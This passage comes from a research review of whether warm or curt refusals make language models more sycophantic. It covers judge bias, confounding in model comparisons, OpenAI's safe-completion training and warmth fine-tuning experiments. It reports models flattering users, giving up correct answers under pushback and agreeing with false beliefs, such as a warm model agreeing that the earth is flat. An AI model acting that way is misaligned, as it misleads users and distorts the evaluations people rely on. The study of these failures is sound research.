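| Flattering | No | 100 | 16 | 96 | 82 |

Switching the refusal wording from cold to warm raised the validation rate by 86 percentage points, although the conclusion was meant to stay the same. The framing scorer flagged most replies in every style.

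The framing scorer did better in another comparison on the same 50 messages, which used pairs of warm replies with the same opening and reasoning but different conclusions. In one example, a parent had barred the grandparents from holding a newborn because they refused flu shots, but gave priority to relatives who had tried to get one and failed to. Both replies began by saying that flu season with a newborn is stressful. One then recommended the same rule for everyone, while the other praised the parent and called the grandparents selfish. The framing scorer flagged 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones, while the validation scorer flagged nearly all of both. But the framing scorer had flagged 70% of the warm, sound replies in the six-style comparison, so its results seem to depend heavily on how a reply is constructed.

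These replies answered requests for advice, but a scorer that counts sympathy for a tired parent would probably also count "Looking for work is exhausting" in a refusal to forge a job reference. Suppose 10% of a test's messages lead to a refusal, and the scorer flags warm and curt refusals as often as it flagged warm and cold replies here. The version of the model that refuses warmly would then score 8.6 points higher than the curt version, even if their other replies were identical. Subtracting the human rate, as Cheng and colleagues do, doesn't remove this gap, because it lowers both scores by the same amount.

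Leaving refusals out of the score would remove this artefact. But training on warm refusals might also make a model more sympathetic in its ordinary answers. That would be a real effect of refusal style and would raise the validation score, but it would be sycophancy only if the sympathy were excessive or came with unwarranted agreement.

### Refusals that are also sycophantic

Counting every refusal as free of sycophancy would also be a mistake. One rubric in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* classifies replies as "sycophancy", "rejection" or "neither", with refusals to answer under "neither". A hedged refusal fits "neither", but it may also fit "sycophancy", which covers replies that validate the user's premise. The rubric has no rule for which label takes priority, so a small change in wording could change the label.

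Patrick Keough's audit of Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap*, scores refusal and sycophancy separately. Keough sent 350 messages to eight models under three conditions: no system prompt, a short instruction to challenge false premises, and a longer set of reasoning steps. This produced 8,830 replies, including some reruns. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview rated each reply from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. Keough also converted each refusal rating into a verdict of refused or complied.

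The verdict explained 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores. Using the full refusal scale instead could raise this to 35% at most. Whether a model refused is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how sycophantic the judge found its reply.

Keough counts 1,658 replies, or 18.78%, as hedged refusals, because they passed as refusals but scored at least 3 for sycophancy. Many weren't refusals in the ordinary sense. More than half were replies to messages that asked the model to approve a lifestyle choice or that contained faulty logic, and these messages often contained nothing harmful to refuse. When one user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", the model called them a visionary, yet the verdict recorded that it had challenged them. The 18.78% is better read as the share of replies that would pass a refusal check despite substantial sycophancy.

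Comparing the two system prompts comes closer to testing the effect of refusal wording. Under both, more than 99% of replies received a verdict of refusal or challenge, but average sycophancy was 1.16 with the short instruction and 1.42 with the longer one. Based on reading the replies, Keough suggests that the longer prompt led models to compensate for refusing with apologetic or validating language. But the prompts also gave different instructions, so this doesn't show that refusal wording caused the difference.

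The audit has several weaknesses:

- The judge is a Gemini model and was one of the eight models it assessed.
- It gave all three ratings in a single pass, so its impression of a reply's tone may have influenced its refusal rating, or the reverse.
- Five people checked 73 of the replies, but they included Keough and three members of Keough's family. Their agreement on how sycophantic a reply was came to a kappa of only 0.21.

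The human raters also hardly separated sycophancy from compliance. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.71, while the AI judge's scores correlated at 0.07 on the same replies. The 29% may therefore partly reflect how AI judges apply the rubric. When three other AI judges scored a sample of 1,200 replies, each one's verdict explained between 33% and 54% of the variance in its own sycophancy scores. The separation therefore appears with other judges too, but its size depends on the judge.

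Longer replies also tended to get higher sycophancy scores. The correlation was 0.51 for requests to help with something unethical, where refusals are most likely. Long replies may be more sycophantic because flattery adds words, but the judge may also give higher scores for length itself. A long apologetic refusal could score higher than a curt one for either reason.

### How much depends on the judge

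Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had two models judge the same replies in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). The judges rated five behaviours, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, from 0 to 3 each, for a total between 0 and 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much stricter than GPT-5. The researchers' statistical model put Sonnet at +0.72 and GPT-5 at −0.72 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of a reply scoring above any given threshold were about four times higher with Sonnet as the judge.

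Replacing GPT-5 with Sonnet as the judge changed scores by 1.44, almost as much as the 1.56 change from replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o as the model being tested. GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models tested. The largest gap between topics was 0.43.

If the same judge scores two versions of a model and is equally strict with all replies, its strictness distorts the comparison only a little. A judge that is strict only about warm wording would create a difference in scores if one version's replies were warmer. Researchers can look for this bias by having several judges score matched replies that differ only in tone, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with ELEPHANT's scorers.

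Even a test of factual answers can depend on wording. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval, which challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts any change in correctness as sycophancy. When they gave the same answers to two judges, GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, with only 29 flagged by both.

The researchers then read 20 cases that Gemini had flagged and their own judge had cleared. In 11 of them, the model had kept its correct answer, and seven of those replies began with a brief concession, such as "You are partly right", before rebutting the claims. These concessions may have misled Gemini. A model trained to soften its refusals might open its corrections the same way, and so appear to give in more often than it does.

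Some methods leave a judge less room to react to tone. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the judge records only which position the model commits to in its first answer and in a later one. It does not decide whether the reply is sycophantic, and the researchers calculate the rates afterwards. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measures how far a model's agreement shifts when users frame the same content in opposite ways, and one of its prompts allows only "yes" or "no". One-word answers have no tone to misjudge, but they can't reveal flattery either.

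### Checking for coldness

A model can get a low sycophancy score by ignoring the user's feelings. If training on curt refusals made a model do this, the change would look like an improvement on a test that measures only sycophancy.

FIGS guards against this by scoring sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user has shared, describing it accurately and leaving personal decisions to them. If someone was humiliated for believing that the earth is flat, a good reply says that the earth is round and recognises that the humiliation hurt. To check that the sympathy is substantive, the judge considers whether the reply would still address that person if the warm words were removed.

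Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 for calibrated validation. In each conversation, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the model's replies. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 is a failure. On a held-out set of conversations, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

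Under an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of them failed at most 5.5% of the validation scenarios. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic model but failed 26.4% of them.

The researchers then tried other system prompts. The table shows two models' failure rates under the ordinary prompt and under one that told them to prioritise accuracy.

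| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary | Sycophancy, accuracy | Validation, ordinary | Validation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

A third prompt, which also included an instruction to show proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without increasing its validation failures. This suggests that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming cold. However, the researchers had tuned the prompt against their own rubric, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

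Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote instructions for replies that ELEPHANT should score best, with no sympathy, no hedging and a challenge to the user's premise wherever possible. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of the 200 resulting replies, but 56.5% failed on calibrated validation. In one case, a person had written about a sudden death in the family and about finding evidence of an affair, and the reply gave a list of orders without mentioning the grief.

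These results depend on a single judge and a single simulated user, and the researchers have an interest in showing that their benchmark detects what others miss. Still, in the six-style comparison, their sycophancy judge flagged 6% of the warm, sound replies and 10% of the cold ones, so it is much better suited than ELEPHANT's validation score to comparing warm and curt versions of a model.

### Checking for stubbornness

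A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score of 0% on the pushback test, but it would also ignore good evidence. Ma and colleagues therefore also take questions that the model got wrong, supply a reference note that supports the correct answer, and count how often the model corrects itself. A model that never changes its answer would score 0% on this test too, which is the worst possible result.

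Before any special training, the four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers on average. When the same note was presented as the user's own opinion, this fell to between 40% and 56%. The models were less likely to accept good evidence when it seemed to come from the user, though most of them often deferred to users who offered no evidence.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing the evidence also fell, by 53.7 points.

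This was an extreme case, but the pattern was common. In both Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, the training reduced yielding on all four sets of questions and weakened updating on three. Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with, didn't become more resistant on any of them. Training on both goals at once helped, but each model still had at least one set of questions on which the two didn't improve together.

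Tests that count every change of position can't detect this drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the scoring method of another benchmark, SYCON Bench, to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence. The method recorded a change of side in 25, but in 14 of those the model had updated correctly and done nothing wrong.

In tests of refusal style, the rates at which a model abandons correct answers and corrects its mistakes are most informative together. If training on curt refusals lowered both rates, the model might simply have become less responsive to any correction. If training on warm refusals raised both, it might have become more responsive to whatever users say, including when they are right. A change in only the first rate would be much better evidence that refusal style had affected sycophancy.

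## Why can comparing existing models not settle the question?

Comparing existing models can show whether those with warmer refusals are also more sycophantic, but not whether the warm refusals cause the sycophancy. Developers shape both behaviours through the same training data, guidelines and safety rules. Any of these can be a confounder, a common cause that makes refusal style and sycophancy vary together even if neither affects the other. Confounders can also hide a real effect.

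### A correlation with no effect behind it

Suppose developers differ in how strongly they train their models to be agreeable. Call the strength of this training U, the warmth of a model's refusals R, and its sycophancy S:

R = U + e₁

S = U + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that influences each behaviour. U, e₁ and e₂ are independent, and each has variance 1. R doesn't appear in the equation for S, so refusal style has no effect on sycophancy.

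R and S still correlate, because both contain U. Their covariance is the variance of U, which is 1. Each has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the correlation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5. A researcher who fitted a line to many such models would predict half a point more sycophancy for every extra point of warmth. But if someone retrained one of the models to refuse more warmly and changed nothing else, its sycophancy would stay the same.

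Comparing models can also hide a real effect. Suppose warmer refusals increase sycophancy by half a point per point of warmth, and U is now a developer's effort to make its model kind but candid. This effort makes refusals warmer and directly lowers sycophancy, so R = U + e₁ and S = 0.5R − U + e₂. The covariance of R and S is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The researcher would find no correlation and might wrongly conclude that refusal style doesn't affect sycophancy.

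Real comparisons also involve few models. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. (The usual method, the Fisher transformation, converts the correlation to 0.55, calculates the limits using a standard error of 1 ÷ √(10 − 3) = 0.38, and converts them back.) For an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval would exclude zero only with at least 16 models.

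Even that assumes the models are independent, but models from one developer usually share data, methods and staff. If ten models came from four developers and each developer's models behaved identically, there would be only four separate observations and the interval would run from −0.89 to 0.99. Adding models from more developers would narrow the interval around the correlation of 0.5, not around the true effect of zero.

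### How one cause can change both behaviours

Preference data are the most obvious candidate for U. In a common form of post-training, people choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a behaviour more common. For light training, the change is approximately

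β × Cov(g, r)

where β is the strength of the training, g records whether a reply shows the behaviour, and r is the reward. The covariance is taken over the replies that the model gave before this training. A behaviour therefore spreads if the replies that show it already tend to earn more reward.

Shapira and colleagues apply this result to sycophancy, but it holds for any behaviour we can score, including apologising in a refusal. Suppose a model endorses a false claim in 30% of its replies and apologises in 50% of its refusals. Suppose also that raters prefer agreeable wording in every kind of reply, so the reward model adds 0.5 to the reward for endorsements and for apologies. If nothing else affects the reward, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of each behaviour by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Endorsements rise to 41% and apologies to 62%, but neither increase caused the other.

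A developer's written guidelines can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including which kinds of requests they should not fully answer, and says that OpenAI trains models to follow it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that OpenAI greatly expanded the document, with changes covering both sycophancy and sensitive topics. Models were to engage with such topics instead of defaulting to extreme caution. A model trained on the new version might refuse differently and flatter less because the new guidelines include both changes. Reading the guidelines isn't enough to correct for this, since OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow them.

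Training that targets sycophancy can also change how a model refuses. If a developer penalises flattery wherever it occurs, the penalty applies to a refusal that begins "You're right to want this" as well as to an answer that praises a bad plan. The resulting model would refuse more plainly and agree less, which would look like evidence that plain refusals reduce sycophancy even though the training caused both changes.

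Model size can confound the comparison in some families. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were often more sycophantic. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. In Li and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B also apologised in far more of its refusals than Qwen3-8B did. A comparison of large and small Qwen3 models could easily show that the more apologetic ones are more sycophantic, even if size, or something correlated with it, explains both. Size isn't a confounder in every family, since the two Llama models that Li and colleagues tested differ in size but refused almost identically.

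A model's date is harder to deal with because many things change over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models almost stopped apologising between early 2024 and early 2026, so anything else that changed steadily over that period will correlate with apologies. Guidelines for model behaviour are one of the things that change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is directly relevant to sycophantic agreement.

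A model can also change while keeping the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone without renaming it. If one team recorded the model's refusals in January and another measured its sycophancy in March, they would have studied different versions. They would probably also have used different judges with different standards.

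A system prompt that tells a chatbot to be friendly may soften both its refusals and its corrections, so a model tested through a company's chat app could look warmer and more sycophantic than one tested without a system prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile of the user to the prompt, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the choice of prompt can change which model looks more sycophantic. System prompts are easier to control than training because researchers can use the same one for every model, but doing so doesn't remove the influence of training.

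Finally, safety policies determine which requests a model refuses, and this affects both measurements. Suppose two models word their refusals in the same way, expressing sympathy in 60% of refusals about self-harm and 10% of refusals about crime. If half of the first model's refusals are about self-harm and the rest are about crime, it expresses sympathy in 35% of its refusals overall. If only a tenth of the second model's refusals are about self-harm, it expresses sympathy in 15%. The first model would seem much warmer, although the two differ only in what they refuse.

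Refusals can also hide sycophancy. In Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues' *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a simulated user discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. A model counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported a claim and with one who opposed it. A model that refused to take a side with either user therefore could not count as sycophantic on that topic.

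When users asked directly for its opinion, Llama 4 Maverick looked less sycophantic than most of the other models, partly because it declined to answer some of them. It refused in 29.8% of these conversations and was sycophantic on 34.2% of topics. When users argued their case without asking for an opinion, it refused in at most 1% of conversations and was sycophantic on 94.7% of topics. Fewer refusals can't explain the whole increase, because arguing also made models that rarely refused more sycophantic. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, went from 65.8% to 92.1%.

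### GPT-5 changed both at once

OpenAI changed how its models refuse and trained them against sycophancy in the same release, GPT-5 (August 2025), so comparing GPT-5 with earlier models can't separate the effects of the two changes.

OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer in full or give a hard refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail. A user asked o3, one of these models, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework composition from 25 metres away, and o3 supplied them. When a more suspiciously worded prompt asked for the same details, o3 refused outright. GPT-5 declined to give the details even when given the first prompt, but it pointed the user to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

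The new method, safe-completion training, has two stages. First, the model learns from example replies written with OpenAI's safety policy to hand. They teach it to choose between answering in full, giving only general information, and declining courteously with a brief reason and some alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The reward is

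r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A reply can earn credit for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goals in another way, for instance with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives.

In response to the request for a forged job reference, a convincing forgery might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. "I can't write that reference" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explained the problem and offered help with a covering letter might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model would learn to explain its refusals and offer other help.

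That changes refusal style, but it also changes refusal decisions, because the model learns to answer in general terms where it would once have refused. OpenAI also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time, allowing a model to give, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves operate. GPT-5's refusals therefore differ from o3's in their wording, in how much help they contain and in which requests receive them.

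Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with hard refusals and one with safe-completions, and kept the architecture, pre-training data and rest of the post-training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each prompt. A model judge marked each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

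The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which lists a hard refusal as an example of a reply that deserves the lowest score. But human reviewers, who compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, also judged the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the other version.

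These tests measured safety, helpfulness and the severity of any harm, but not sycophancy. Comparing the two versions avoids most of the confounders above, so giving both a pushback test would show whether safe-completion training as a whole affects sycophantic agreement. It would not show whether the wording of refusals was responsible.

The sycophancy figures come from a different comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out a sycophantic reply:

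| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5 main | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.040 |

In early tests with real users, sycophancy was also 69% less common in GPT-5 main than in GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

Sycophancy fell as apologies in refusals became rarer. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o apologised in nearly all of its refusals and the later GPT-5.3 in very few. But the change in refusals may not have caused the fall in sycophancy, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. The company scored the model's replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This training alone could account for the whole improvement.

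The scores are also consistent with more than one explanation. GPT-5 main's sycophancy score was 0.093 lower than GPT-4o's. The training against sycophancy might have lowered the score by 0.093 while safe-completions had no effect, or it might have lowered it by 0.120 while safe-completions raised it by 0.027. Every other difference between the models adds another unknown. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training versions of GPT-5 with only one of the changes, but outsiders cannot.

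The choice of baseline further weakens the comparison. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 thinking with its predecessor, o3, but the system card gives no sycophancy score for o3. Its sycophancy baseline is GPT-4o, which had recently had a well-known sycophancy problem. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because of it and adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use.

### Do the training stages of one model give a better comparison?

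Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. A typical series has a base model produced by pre-training, a version trained to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), a version trained on pairs of better and worse replies (preference training), and the released model. These models share a developer, size, architecture and pre-training data, so comparing them avoids many of the confounders that affect comparisons between companies.

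*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and varied who made the claim and how confidently. In another test, they objected after the model answered.

For the first test, they measured how firmly the model held its answer separately from how far the claim moved it:

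lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the claim − lead after it

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a log-probability lead of 2.08. Another gives them 50% and 25%, a lead of 0.69. If a user's claim reduces both leads by 1.5, the first model keeps its answer and the second switches. Post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times larger. Counting changed answers would therefore make trained models look less sycophantic than base models in this test, even if users' claims influenced them just as much.

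With this correction, sycophancy turned out to have more than one origin. Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and the kinds of claim that had more influence on a base model generally also had more influence on the models trained from it. For ten comparisons, such as a professor's claim against an unreliable stranger's, the same claim had more influence on both the released model and its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

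However, the tendency to give way in conversation mostly appeared in post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that base models generally gave way much less than their post-trained versions.

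The post-training stages that increased sycophancy differed between models. In the Tülu-3 family, sycophancy was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at every stage. Blank and colleagues found that in OLMo 3, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned rose from 12% to 32% during preference training and stayed about the same afterwards.

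Each stage also changes many things at once. Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to hold a conversation, follow instructions, refuse some requests and word those refusals in a certain way. If refusals became warmer and sycophancy rose during the same stage, comparing stages would have the same flaw as comparing companies, except that U would vary between stages. These studies didn't measure refusal style, so they can't show whether it changed together with sycophancy. The 13-checkpoint study also states that it can't identify which ingredient of post-training produces which behaviour.

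### What changing the preference data can show

Blank and colleagues went further and changed the training data. In about half of the preference data for OLMo 3, Qwen3-32B had written every reply labeled better and Qwen3-0.6B every reply labeled worse. A model trained on this half alone abandoned 35% of its correct answers under pressure. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, the trained model abandoned only 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on replies from different pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates.

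The sycophancy was almost invisible in the data. In the full preference dataset, the better replies endorsed the user's position slightly less often than the worse ones (5.93% compared with 6.41%). Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it. A student model might pick up its teacher's refusal style through a similarly faint signal. Refusal style and sycophancy would then both come from the teacher, and a search of the training data for flattering refusals might miss the connection.

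Swapping the labels gives much better evidence than comparing stages, because it keeps the prompts and replies the same and changes only which reply counts as better. But the two teachers differ in quality and probably in how they refuse, so the swap also reversed those signals.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies from three datasets on their seven-step agreement scale to check whether people prefer more agreeable replies. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. All figures are in percentage points.

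| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful reply | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People tended to prefer agreeable replies, but often where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena they also preferred agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while in Community Alignment they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A developer's choice of preference data could therefore make its model more or less sycophantic, and perhaps also change its refusals. The audit alone can't show how large this effect would be, because the researchers didn't train models on this data.

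The researchers did run a training experiment with a different source of reward, a model judge that graded the replies of Llama 3.2 3B using rubrics based on 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one version of the model with a rubric that rewarded it and another with a rubric that rewarded its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the versions rewarded for the values and 36.93% in those rewarded for the opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. The largest difference, 5.98 points, was for supportiveness, whose rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers had picked these 20 values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. A set of 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

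This experiment shows that the grading rubric can affect sycophancy. But the rubric applied to all of the model's replies, including any refusals, so rewarding supportiveness could have made refusals gentler and agreement more common, as U does in the example with ten models.

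## Does changing a model's tone change its sycophancy?

Training a model to be warmer in all its replies can make it more sycophantic, though the effect varies between models and is smaller than the best-known figures. The two closest experiments changed the style of every reply, including refusals, so they can't isolate the effect of making only refusals warmer.

### Training five models to be warmer

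*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports the larger of the two experiments. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in the voice of a close, supportive friend. They told it to add sympathy, reassurance, informal language and words like "we" without changing the facts or technical content. To check the content, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

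They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they used an older language model, GPT-2, to measure how much more likely each model's replies were to follow phrases like "My friend said" than phrases like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

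The tests had 1,625 questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also asked each question with a wrong belief attached, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In some versions, the user also expressed an emotion. When a sad user said that the earth was flat, an original model corrected the mistake, while a warm one sympathised and agreed.

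Warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a wrong belief, the increase was 11 points.

### How much of the effect is sycophancy?

The 11-point figure overstates the effect on sycophancy, because warm models also made more mistakes when users expressed no belief. Across all versions of the questions, warmth raised the error rate by 7.6 points when users stated no belief and by 11.0 points when they did. Only the difference, 3.4 points, reflects a greater tendency to follow the user. The study's definition of sycophancy relies on this kind of comparison, which cancels out questions that a model gets wrong either way.

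The researchers also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. This figure doesn't seem to exclude the mistakes warm models make even when users state no false belief. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives each model's accuracy. When users stated a false belief but no emotion, the original models' error rates averaged 23.5% and the warm models' averaged 32.1%, which is 37% higher.

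The same figures also give an estimate of each model's sycophancy. GPT-4o answered 91.85% of the plain questions correctly, but 89.45% when the user stated a false belief. It therefore lost 2.40 ÷ 91.85, or 2.6%, of its correct answers. The table shows this loss for each version of each model. "Prompted warm" is the original model with a system prompt telling it to be warm, and "trained cold" is the original model fine-tuned on replies with the warmth removed. The preprint reports results for these two versions on only two models.

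| Model | Original | Trained warm | Prompted warm | Trained cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 5.7% | 12.8% | – | – |
| Mistral-Small | 8.9% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Qwen-32B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| Llama-70B | 8.6% | 8.7% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 5.8% | – | – |

These are net losses, so answers that the false belief turned from wrong to right offset those it turned from right to wrong. Each figure comes from about 1,600 questions, so a change of a point or two could easily be noise.

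Warmth training more than doubled the loss in three models and left it about the same in the other two, Mistral-Small and Llama-70B. Mistral-Small's accuracy on plain questions fell by 15 points, the largest drop of any model, but it didn't follow users' false beliefs any more than before. It did become more sycophantic when the user also expressed sadness, with the loss rising from 8.8% to 16.5%, while Llama-70B did not.

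Llama-70B answered more plain questions correctly with the warm system prompt than without it (82.5% compared with 78.1%), but it gave up more of those correct answers when the user disagreed. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that system prompts had weaker and less consistent effects than training. That is true of overall accuracy, but in both models the prompt had at least as large an effect as training on how often the model gave up correct answers when the user disagreed.

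### Was warmth responsible?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers ran several checks for damage. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests at about the same rates as the originals.

Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. Longer replies tended to contain slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character gap would account for about half a point. Warmth still raised errors by 7.0 points after adjustment for length.

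The most informative check in the published study was a set of cold models. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout. The conversations or training settings alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the damage in these models.

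However, the cold replies were probably closer to what the models would have written anyway, so learning them may have required a smaller change. The cold training also improved Llama-70B's accuracy without making it less sycophantic, as the table shows. The warm and cold versions of Llama-70B were almost equally sycophantic.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added a control that the Oxford study lacked by also training models on the same conversations with the original wording. It used three models and 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the percentage of non-sycophantic answers on a multiple-choice test in which users reveal their views.

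| Model | TruthfulQA: before | Original wording | Warm wording | Non-sycophantic: before | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 65 | 65 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 73 | 76 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Training on the original wording lowered TruthfulQA scores as much as training on the warm wording, or slightly more. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

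This weakens the Oxford result less than it might seem to, because Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a cold version of Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies. Their cold controls used larger models and a tenth as many conversations. Both results could be right if heavy training on this material harms small models whatever its tone, while the harm to larger models comes mainly from the warmth.

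Shi and colleagues' sycophancy figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of warmth. The models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training, so there was almost no room for an increase. The rates for the warm and original wordings differed by less than one percentage point in each model, or at most eight of the 900 questions.

Their objection also applies more directly to the loss of accuracy than to the extra 3.4 points of sycophancy, because general damage partly cancels out when the same model answers with and without a false belief. It may not cancel out completely, because a damaged model's correct answers may be less stable and so easier to flip, as in the study of 13 training checkpoints. A neutral control measured with the Oxford method would settle this.

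### Compliments, emojis and a deluded user

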